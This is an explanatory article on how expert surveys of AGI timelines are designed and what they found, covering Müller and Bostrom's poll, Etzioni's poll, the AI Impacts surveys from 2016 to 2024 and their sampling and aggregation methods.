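# Expert surveys on when AGI will arrive: how they are run and what they have found

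## What does an expert survey of AI timelines ask, and what do its terms mean?

In an expert survey of AI timelines, people who work on artificial intelligence estimate when machines will reach a stated level of ability. The level that gets the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive work. Such surveys go back to the early 1970s, but the three best known are more recent. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The research project AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025.

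Researchers who had published at a leading AI conference answered the AI Impacts survey of October 2023 through an emailed link. Each respondent read the description of a milestone, an achievement by AI systems that could be as small as folding laundry or as large as doing every task that humans do. The respondent then gave three pairs of a year and a probability. One version of the questionnaire gave the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and respondents filled in how many years it would take for the milestone to be that likely to have happened.

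Suppose she writes 5, 20 and 60 years. Counting from 2023, she is giving the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2083. These probabilities are cumulative, so the 50% includes the 10% chance that it arrives by 2028, which leaves a 40% chance that it arrives after 2028 but by 2043. The remaining 10% is the chance that it arrives after 2083 or never.

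On a graph of probability against year, her three points lie on a rising curve. The curve can flatten but it can't fall, because anything that has happened by 2043 has also happened by 2083. Three points don't determine the curve between them, so the analyst has to choose a smooth shape that runs close to them. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that choosing this shape and later combining many people's curves both require judgement.

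The year in which a curve crosses 50% is its 50% date, here 2043. This means she thinks the milestone is about as likely to arrive before that year as after it, not that she predicts it will arrive in 2043. She also gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2028.

Statisticians call that halfway point the median of her curve. Researchers also use medians to summarise a group's answers. Say that she and four colleagues give 50% dates of 2032, 2040, 2043, 2070 and 2200. The median is the middle answer when the dates are in order, which is 2043. The mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 2077, because the 2200 answer makes it more than thirty years later. If that colleague had written 3000, the median would still be 2043. Müller and Bostrom point out that extreme answers in timeline surveys shift the mean in only one direction, because an answer can be thousands of years in the future but nobody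 can name a year that has already passed.

AI Impacts uses the name "fixed-probabilities format" for questions that supply the probabilities and ask for the dates. Half of its respondents get the fixed-years format instead, which supplies the dates (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and asks for the probability of each. If the woman in the example held consistent views, she might answer 25%, 50% and 85%, which are three other points on the same curve. In actual surveys, answers to the fixed-years format imply later dates than answers to the fixed-probabilities format.

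### Two milestones called HLMI, and one called FAOL

How informative a forecast date is depends on the milestone it refers to. The two most cited survey projects use the same term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for two different milestones.

Müller and Bostrom define an HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They wanted a definition based on what a machine does. They thought "human-level intelligence" was too vague and too likely to put respondents off, and they avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because those terms would have tied the questionnaire to particular camps. But one expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have.

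*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, gives the AI Impacts definition in full. HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore any part of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a juror.

AI Impacts' definition is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. It replaces "most" with "every", requires machines to beat human workers rather than match a typical person, and adds the condition that they be cheaper. If by 2035 machines could do four-fifths of all professions about as well as an average worker, but cost more to run than the worker's wage and could not wire a house, they would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI but not AI Impacts'. It is hard to construct a case that meets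 only AI Impacts' definition.

AI Impacts also asks some respondents about full automation of labor, or FAOL. An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, again leaving aside any intrinsic advantage of being human. FAOL is reached when this is true of all occupations. The definition is very close to the AI Impacts version of HLMI, since a job is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues note that reaching HLMI seems to imply that FAOL has arrived or is near. Yet respondents give much later dates for FAOL. In the 2024 survey the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and there is no settled explanation for the gap.

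### Feasibility, and the other conditions

Both AI Impacts definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents are asked to estimate when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Truck driving, for example, would be fully automatable once machines could drive every route better and more cheaply than humans, even if the law kept a human in each cab for another twenty years. For the smaller milestones, AI Impacts defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it within a year if it chose to.

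The FAOL question is only about capability, but people often lose sight of this when they quote the results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, write that FAOL also requires economic deployment. At one point they also attribute Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to AI Impacts, which shows how much trouble the shared name can cause. But they usefully separate the first existence of a capability from its use in everyday products, and both of these from measurable effects on the economy. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore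 not disagree.

Respondents to both versions of the HLMI question must also assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, a condition that seldom appears in headlines. A respondent who gives 2043 as her 50% date may therefore expect a later date in practice, if she thinks a major war or other catastrophe has a fair chance of disrupting research first. Each respondent has to decide whether a deliberate government halt to AI research would count as a "negative disruption".

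The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. The clearest evidence comes from a survey that asked the same people about several milestones. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. It asked when AI systems, taken together, would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The median answer for a 50% chance was 10 years for half of the tasks, 25 years for 90% of them and 50 years for 99%.

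They also asked about a single broad system instead of a collection of specialised ones. This moved the median forecast for the 90% milestone from 25 years away to 32.5, but didn't change the median for 99%. The forecasts are now eight years old and mainly of historical interest, but the effect of the definition is still relevant. The same experts, in one sitting, gave answers forty years apart depending on how much of human work the milestone covered. If one survey reports 2040 and another 2060, and their definitions differ by that much, the two groups of experts may hold the same view of the future.

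### One-off polls, repeated surveys and panels

The simplest design is the one-off poll, such as the 2018 conference survey or Müller and Bostrom's poll, which they hoped to repeat. A one-off poll records what a particular group thought in a particular month. It can't show whether opinion is changing, and comparing it with a different poll from another year is difficult because the two may define their terms differently.

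AI Impacts asks nearly the same questions in each edition of its survey, with a fresh sample each time. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Because the wording stays almost constant, a shift in the dates can't come from a new definition, but it could come from a change in who is surveyed. In 2023, AI Impacts went from inviting researchers who had published at two venues to inviting those from six, and the 50% date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Grace and colleagues checked whether the newcomers were responsible and found that their opinions resembled those of respondents from the two original venues, so most of the shift was probably a real change of opinion in the field. Because each edition draws a new sample, however, the survey can't track how individual researchers change their minds.

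LEAP, a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, repeatedly surveys the same experts about both distant milestones and near ones that events will soon settle. One near question uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks and grades each task by how long it takes a human expert. In a survey that opened in April 2026, panelists forecast the longest tasks that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the launch of the survey. Anyone will be able to check that forecast early in 2027, whereas a forecast about 2047 can't be checked for decades. The drawback of a standing panel is that all its results depend on one set of people and on how the institute chose them.

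### Polls before 2012

The early polls were small, and most surveyed whoever happened to be present. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the first in 1973. He had asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom, who compiled these older results, print his figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are more likely to be head counts. If so, 44 of 62 people answered 50 years or more.

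At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, organisers put a similar question to the audience through wireless voting devices, and 100 of the 123 people who voted said that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years off or would never come. Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 participants at an AGI conference and got 50% dates of 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Three years of progress can hardly explain so large a difference from Dartmouth, but the questions also differed, and people who attend an AGI conference have mostly decided already that AGI is worth working on. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 people at another specialist conference for the years by which they saw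 a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, and the median 50% date was 2050. Researchers still use essentially the same three-part question.

### Why ask people at all?

Researchers can't estimate when AGI will arrive by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. No existing system does every human task better and more cheaply than people do, and researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists under looser definitions. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. By that definition, 22.3% of them said AGI already exists, according to the Romanian technology site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

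Some models compute a date for AGI, but none is generally accepted. The most influential, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020, projects when the computing power available to AI developers will match estimates of what the human brain uses. It originally put AGI at around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that analysts who have since fed newer trends into models of this type get central estimates of around 2030. Because their results can shift by two decades when the inputs change, these models have not replaced expert judgement. They also rely on it, since using the brain as a yardstick was itself an expert judgement.

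Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, gives a practical argument for them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about the future, usually an unstated one. Grace agrees that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better, but argues that without one, the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. However, the people surveyed may not be well-informed about everything that matters. AI researchers know the technology and how it has developed, but Grace and colleagues concede that these researchers are not experts in forecasting. The researchers may also know little about the money and politics that affect how fast AI develops.

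Grace's other reason for surveying AI researchers is to directly test claims made in public debate about what they believe, such as the claim that nobody in the field worries about human extinction. A survey can do this even if every predicted date turns out wrong. Müller and Bostrom also wanted to know how opinion was distributed, so they ran their poll even though they knew that predictions of AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead no matter when people make them.

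## How did Müller and Bostrom poll experts, and what did they find?

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom emailed a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. People who hadn't answered got reminders after ten and twenty days. The two men sent the email in both their names and told recipients that Bostrom would use the answers in his coming book, *Superintelligence* (2014). They received 170 responses. Their most quoted result is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, in the weaker sense of a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical human.

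### The four groups

Müller had organised a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Its 88 participants received the questionnaire more than a year later, and 43 answered. Most of the 88 were theorists who did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy.

The second group came from two linked conferences on AGI, held in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom organised one and hosted the other. They announced the poll to the 111 participants in person and sent it out about ten days later, and 72 answered. Most participants did technical work, but they believed that AI research should go back to pursuing general intelligence directly, a minority view at the time.

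In April 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body of about 250 members that admits only published researchers. They couldn't get the members' individual addresses, so they wrote to the mailing list, and only 26 people answered.

For the last group, they used Microsoft Academic Search, a database of publications, to list the 100 most cited authors in AI as of May 2013. They replaced authors who had died with the next most cited living ones and searched the web for everyone's email address. The group was senior and older than the average academic, and many of its members worked in the United States. Twenty-nine of the 100 answered.

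| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Combined | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

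The dates are medians. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* has a different version of this table. It lists a response rate of 43% for the philosophy conference, but the poll's own results page, on the PT-AI website, lists 49%. The 43 looks like the number of people who answered, copied into the wrong column. AI Impacts also lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 as the dates from the most cited authors, but those are the combined dates. The most cited authors' 50% date was ten years later than the combined one.

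The 170 responses came from slightly fewer than 170 people. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom emailed them only once but counted their responses in each group.

### The questions, in order

Müller and Bostrom first asked respondents to choose, from a list of 17, the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. They wanted people to think about what HLMI would involve before they estimated when it would arrive. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%, and artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, came fourth at 39.6%. In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a brain in software, but none of the most cited authors did. The approaches people chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

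For the second question, respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption and chose the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI. They could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". Two people ticked "never" for the 10% date, 7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date.

Someone who ticks "never" only for 90% may still think that HLMI will probably arrive one day. If she puts the chance that it ever arrives at 80%, for example, her probability never reaches 90%.

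Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians. This hardly matters for the 50% date, which only 7 respondents answered with "never", but it does matter for the 90% date. If all 170 respondents answered that question, 142 named a year and 28 said "never", and 2075 is the median of the 142. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median 14 places down the list, so the combined 90% date would probably be later than 2075.

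Müller and Bostrom then asked how likely it was that superintelligence would follow within 2 years and within 30 years, if HLMI existed. They defined superintelligence as a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The combined medians were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years. For the 30-year period, the AGI group gave the highest median, 90%, compared with 60% for the philosophy conference, 55% for the Greek association and 50% for the most cited authors.

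The last main question was whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity in the long run. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad ("existential catastrophe"). On average, they gave the two bad outcomes a combined 31%. The average was 36% in the AGI group and 35% at the philosophy conference, but 21% among the most cited authors and 19% in the Greek association.

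Respondents also rated their own expertise on these questions from 0 to 9, and the average was 5.85. Of the 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their main discipline and 20 gave philosophy.

### What the combined date is a median of

The combined dates became the best known. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, part of an online study guide to Bostrom's book, presents 2022, 2040 and 2075 as the median dates from surveys of AI researchers. That makes them sound like the median estimates of a representative sample of the field.

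Müller and Bostrom polled four lists of people, two of them from events that Müller or Bostrom had helped to run, rather than a random sample of one population. When a pollster takes a random sample of voters, the sample's median estimates the median of all voters, and a larger sample makes the estimate better. Müller and Bostrom's combined median is only the middle of the answers they received, so it depends on how many people each group contributed.

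The AGI conferences supplied 20% of the people invited but 42% of the responses. The Greek association supplied 46% of the people invited and 15% of the responses. A combined median has to fall somewhere between the lowest group median and the highest, and in this case the 50% date is the same as the lowest, the AGI group's 2040. The other three groups gave 2048, 2050 and 2050. (It probably helped that people like round years, so that many answers would have been exactly 2040 or 2050.)

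If the Greek researchers had responded at the same rate as the AGI participants, there would have been about 160 of them instead of 26, more than twice as many as in the AGI group. The combined 50% date would then probably have been closer to 2050, without anyone changing their forecast. The size of the AGI group also affected the superintelligence result, where the combined figure of 75% is well above the median of every other group. Müller and Bostrom published the results for each group, and their abstract gives the 50% date as "around 2040-2050", which is a fairer summary than 2040.

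The most cited authors are a better guide than the combined results to what established AI researchers thought. Their 50% date was ten years later than the combined one, but their 90% date was five years earlier, 2070 against 2075. They expected HLMI later but seem to have been surer that it would arrive this century, although the "never" answers, which Müller and Bostrom didn't break down by group, could change that. Only 29 of the 100 answered, so a few different respondents could have moved these dates by years. Müller and Bostrom pressed some of the people who hadn't replied, but got only three more answers across two groups.

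### Etzioni's poll, and the reply

Oren Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, attacked Bostrom's use of these polls in a September 2016 article. He thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people, and had already run his own poll. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers with long records of significant contributions to the field. Eighty (41%) replied.

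According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Etzioni asked when we will achieve superintelligence, quoting Bostrom's definition of it as "an intellect that is much smarter than the best human brains in practically every ...". Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that few experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat.

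Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anybody about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most cited authors who responded saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Someone who expects a distant date can also still be worried, as Russell was, though he had answered Etzioni's poll with "more than 25 years". Bostrom had written that the medians from his own survey put too little probability on late dates.

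They also argued that the two sets of results agree, and a simple comparison supports this. A respondent whose answers match the medians of the most cited authors gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2050, so her chance of HLMI by 2041, 25 years after Etzioni's poll, is probably below 50%. Her chance of superintelligence by then must be lower still, because a machine that far surpasses every human in most professions can also match a typical one. Of Etzioni's four options, she would pick "more than 25 years", as most of his Fellows did. Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe was a research associate, also reported that a more detailed analysis by Dafoe and Russell had found the results similar. The institute is not a neutral source, but the comparison above doesn't rely on its report.

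Dafoe and Russell were less careful when they suggested that Etzioni could have run the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". A Fellow who thought superintelligence had a 60% chance of ever arriving would also have picked "more than 25 years", without thinking it inevitable. The "never" answers are ambiguous for the same reason. A quarter of the Fellows chose "never", against 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents for the 50% date, but a Fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence couldn't say so and might well have chosen "never" too. Superintelligence is also a harder milestone than HLMI. The Fellows may have been more sceptical than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, but Etzioni's poll can't establish this because he changed both the people and the question.

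Etzioni responded in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that his article had supplied some.

### Does it matter who answers?

Etzioni's suspicion about the sample was reasonable, even though his poll was a poor test of it. The best evidence comes from polls in which different people answered the same question. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, everyone answered the same questions, so the wording can't explain why the AGI group gave 2040 and the other groups gave about 2050.

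The 2018 conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues shows the same pattern. One of their three conferences incorporated the annual AGI meeting, and its attendees gave earlier dates, with more certainty, than those at the two mainstream conferences. Their 50% date for a single broad system able to do 90% of paid human tasks was about half as many years away, after allowing for respondents' jobs, regions and gender, and assuming the paper's logarithms are natural, as is usual. Public predictions show a similar gap. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* analyses a collection of them, and among those made since 2000, the median date is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

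People may go into AGI research because they already think AGI is near, but they may also know something that others don't, so the gap alone doesn't show which group is right.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, ran a test closer to Müller and Bostrom's survey than Etzioni's was. He kept their definition of HLMI and their three probabilities, but polled authors from leading AI and robotics conferences, along with Fellows of a robotics society. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the 200 AI experts and 2065 among the 101 robotics experts. Walsh also polled 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, most of them presumably not experts. Their 50% date was 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's combined figure.

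Walsh's AI experts gave 2061, 21 years later than the combined 2040. About ten of those years seem to come from who was sampled, since Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors had already said 2050. The other eleven are harder to explain. Walsh's respondents chose from a short list of dates (2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100 or never) instead of naming any year, and they first judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation. Either difference could have moved their answers. The four years between the polls probably didn't push the date back, because deep learning had made striking progress in that time and Walsh had thought this might bring the forecasts forward.

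## How are the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 to 2024 run?

AI Impacts uses a single rule to decide whom to invite. In 2023, it tried to reach everyone who had published a paper in the previous year at any of six leading AI research venues. Müller and Bostrom instead combined four lists of people, and the number of replies from each list affected their result.

Five of the six venues are conferences, because machine learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences. NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) are the most prestigious in machine learning. AAAI, run by the association whose Fellows Etzioni polled, and IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) rank slightly lower but cover a wider range of AI. The sixth is a journal,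 the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

Outsiders can check this rule, and it doesn't depend on which experts the organisers know. It also treats all authors alike, so a doctoral student listed fifth on one paper gets the same single invitation as a professor with ten papers.

But the rule leaves out anyone who doesn't publish at these venues. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey team thinks its sample probably under-represents people at the companies building the most advanced AI, because those companies publish less and less there. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, since these people may never be invited.

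### From a list of names to 2,778 respondents

For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers at the six venues. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%, by searching those papers, other AI publications and elsewhere. They had also publicly registered their plan for the survey and its analysis, which makes it harder to choose a method after seeing which one gives the most striking result.

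AI Impacts put the addresses in random order and set aside the first 2,006 for a pilot. It offered payment to half of this group, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The pilot group received an advance notice on 5 October and everyone else on 10 October. The notice invited questions, and the team discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back.

The team invited the pilot group on 11 October. People in the paid half were substantially more likely to respond, so the team decided to pay everyone, including the half that had not been promised payment. It sent invitations to the remaining 18,060 addresses on 15 October and reminders on 17, 20, 22 and 23 October, then closed the survey on 24 October. Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 didn't work. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15% of the other 18,459.

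Sending four reminders in a week appears to increase the response rate. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace notes that 8% to 9% of recipients responded when she tested different versions of the invitation in 2022, compared with about 17% after several reminders.

The team paid respondents $50 for a questionnaire that it estimated would take a median of 16 minutes, or almost $190 an hour. Respondents could choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to one of 15 charities, although in some countries only the donation was available. The payment is meant to attract researchers with no particular interest in the subject, since people who worry about AI, or who are tired of others' worries about it, might answer for free.

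The team kept the invitation vague for the same reason. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk or human extinction, which some of the questions cover. The team emailed each author a private link rather than relying on colleagues to pass the survey around. But the emails included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier editions, so recipients could find out more before deciding whether to take part.

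### Testing the questions

To find questions that respondents might misunderstand, AI Impacts has testers take the survey while thinking aloud. They explain what they believe each question means and how they arrive at an answer. For the questions added in 2023, the testers included AI researchers and computer science graduate students, and the team revised the wording over several rounds.

Suppose a tester using the fixed-years format gives a milestone a 20% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 50 years, and says she is making sure the numbers add up to 100. She has misunderstood the question, which asks for the total probability by each date, and has divided the probability among three periods instead. Her actual view is 20%, 50% and 100%. Without her explanation, the mistake would be hard to spot, because her original numbers are also a valid set of answers.

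Despite testing, some respondents misunderstood the questions. In the 2023 survey, 206 respondents gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as 40% within 10 years and 30% within 20. Grace and colleagues discarded these answers because they are logically impossible. If the same person had also given probabilities that added up to 100%, they discarded those too, since this suggested that the person had misunderstood the format throughout. Together with the removal of incomplete and non-numerical answers, this excluded about 8% of the 17,793 answers about the timing of milestones. The team corrected some other mistakes, such as changing 2033 to 10 when a question asked for a number of years.

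### A random path through the questionnaire

The 2023 survey gave each respondent a randomly chosen part of a long questionnaire, because few people would have finished the whole thing. It included 39 narrow tasks and asked for three numbers for each, so a full set of answers would have required 117 numbers, in addition to the questions about AGI and its effects.

Each respondent is randomly given either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities format, with equal chances, and keeps it for every timing question because switching would be confusing. Respondents are also randomly assigned a question about either HLMI (all tasks) or FAOL (all occupations). More people got the HLMI question, and after unusable answers were removed, there were 1,714 forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

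Respondents in the FAOL group first estimate when machines will be able to fully take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next, they think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable and estimate a date for it. Finally, they give their forecast for all occupations. People in the HLMI group answer their question without considering specific occupations first.

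Every respondent also gets four of the 39 tasks. One person might get folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee, building any LEGO set from its instructions, matching the best human entrants in the Putnam (a difficult university mathematics contest) and writing a story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. Each task received around 250 forecasts, about half of which would have been in each format. The total would have been about 285 per task if all 2,778 respondents had answered all four of theirs, but some left early or gave unusable answers.

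Random allocation makes the survey shorter and also makes it a set of experiments. The people who got the fixed-years format differ only by chance from those who got the fixed-probabilities format, so with hundreds of people in each group, a large difference between their forecasts must come mostly from the format. The same applies to HLMI and FAOL, but those two questions differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

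A drawback of this design is that nobody forecasts both HLMI and FAOL, so nobody could notice a gap of decades between their own forecasts and reconsider. The survey can show that researchers as a group give inconsistent answers, but not how any one of them would resolve the inconsistency.

### Why some questions have so few answers

Because of the random path, the number of answers varies enormously from question to question. These are some of the totals for 2023:

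| Question | Answers analysed | Share of 2,778 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI on humanity | 2,704 | 97% |
| Date of HLMI | 1,714 | 62% |
| Concern about 11 possible scenarios | 1,345 | 48% |
| Whether AI in 2028 will explain its decisions truthfully | 912 | 33% |
| Date of FAOL | 774 | 28% |
| Preferred speed of AI progress | 675 | 24% |
| Whether AI doing research would rapidly speed up technology | 299 | 11% |
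| Date of any one of the 39 tasks | about 250 | 9% |

When only 299 of the 2,778 respondents answered a question, most of the others had never seen it. Excluding questions about respondents' backgrounds, open-ended questions and follow-ups that only some people needed to answer, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The lowest figure was 90%, for the number of years until the job of AI researcher could be fully automated. The highest was 100%, for the long-run effect of HLMI, probably because the software didn't allow people to skip it.

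AI Impacts wrote three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and gave each respondent only one. The versions received 1,321, 661 and 655 answers, a total of 2,637, or 95% of all respondents. These questions have caused the most confusion, because a reader who sees only the 655 answers to the version about the next 100 years can conclude that three-quarters of respondents avoided the subject.

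A smaller group does give a less precise result. If half of a random group of 299 people agree with a statement, the usual margin of error is about 6 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 2 points for a group of 2,778. But chance alone decides who is in the smaller group, so its answers shouldn't lean towards any particular view. (Both margins assume that the people who answered the survey resemble those who didn't, which random allocation can't guarantee.)

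This defence works better for 2023 than for 2022, because 95% of respondents reached the end of the questionnaire in 2023, compared with 73% (536 of 738) in 2022. When a question near the end of the 2022 survey has few answers, it is partly because some people had already quit.

### The four editions

Grace has led all four editions, each with a different group of co-authors.

| Edition | When people answered | Venues | Number analysed | Results published |
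|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 2017; journal version 2018 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | August 2022 |
| 2023 | 11 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | January 2024; journal version October 2025 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | The same six as in 2023 | 1,580 | September 2026 |

The time between answering and publication varies widely. Grace (2022) posted preliminary results on 4 August 2022, one day after that year's survey closed. The surveys are also unevenly spaced, with a six-year gap after the first, so they can't show whether opinion moved steadily between 2016 and 2022 or shifted back and forth.

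To make the editions comparable, the team has kept the definitions of HLMI and FAOL, the two formats and nearly all of the questions. The last date in the fixed-years format is normally 50 years ahead, but an early version of the HLMI question mistakenly used 40. The team has kept the 40-year date in that question so that new answers can be compared with old ones.

The team also kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. They made small edits to descriptions that had become inaccurate, but some old background notes remained. One task is to recognise a new kind of object after seeing a single labelled picture of it. In 2023, its description still included the line "currently, deep networks often need hundreds of examples" and cited research from 2015. Respondents who took this at face value would have started from an outdated picture of AI, but rewriting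 it would have made the forecasts harder to compare with earlier ones.

The survey changed most in 2023, when the team added seven tasks to the existing 32, including installing the electrical wiring in a new house, building a website that can take payments and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further to improve it). The team also added questions about the traits of future AI systems and how fast respondents would like AI to progress.

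The team invited more than three times as many people in 2023 as in 2022, partly because it expanded the survey from two venues to six. It also invited all the authors in 2023, whereas in 2022 it had split its address list equally with another survey and could invite only a randomly chosen half. Of the people who opened the 2023 survey, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, so the team had large groups of both these researchers and newcomers when it checked whether their opinions differed.

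AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023. Earlier questions can influence how people answer later ones, so even answers to identically worded questions may not be directly comparable between 2022 and 2023. There is no particular evidence that the new order affected the AGI forecasts, but comparing the two editions can't rule it out.

The 2024 edition invited people who had published in the same six venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that the team emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, but analysed only 1,580 because the other 472 (23%) came from people invited by mistake. Excluding those responses was correct, whatever they said, but having to exclude so many suggests that the invitation list had many errors. If the people invited by mistake were as likely to respond as everyone else, they received about 4,600 of the invitations. The exclusion is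 also slightly awkward for AI Impacts, because Grace's FAQ had criticised a rival survey for apparently excluding 20% of its completed responses.

The 2023 edition had 1,198 more respondents than the 2024 edition and went to slightly more addresses, so AI Impacts can't be right when it describes the 2024 edition on its website as "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time".

When AI Impacts posted the FAQ on 31 October 2025, Grace wrote that the 2024 results were "coming soon". They came out in September 2026, according to Portfolio and Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. By then, the answers were 21 months old and predated all the AI models released in 2025 and 2026.

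## How are thousands of answers combined into one date?

About half of the 1,714 HLMI forecasts from 2023 consist of dates and the rest of probabilities, so AI Impacts couldn't simply put the answers in order and take the middle one. It used the method that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, averaged all the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%, which was 2047.

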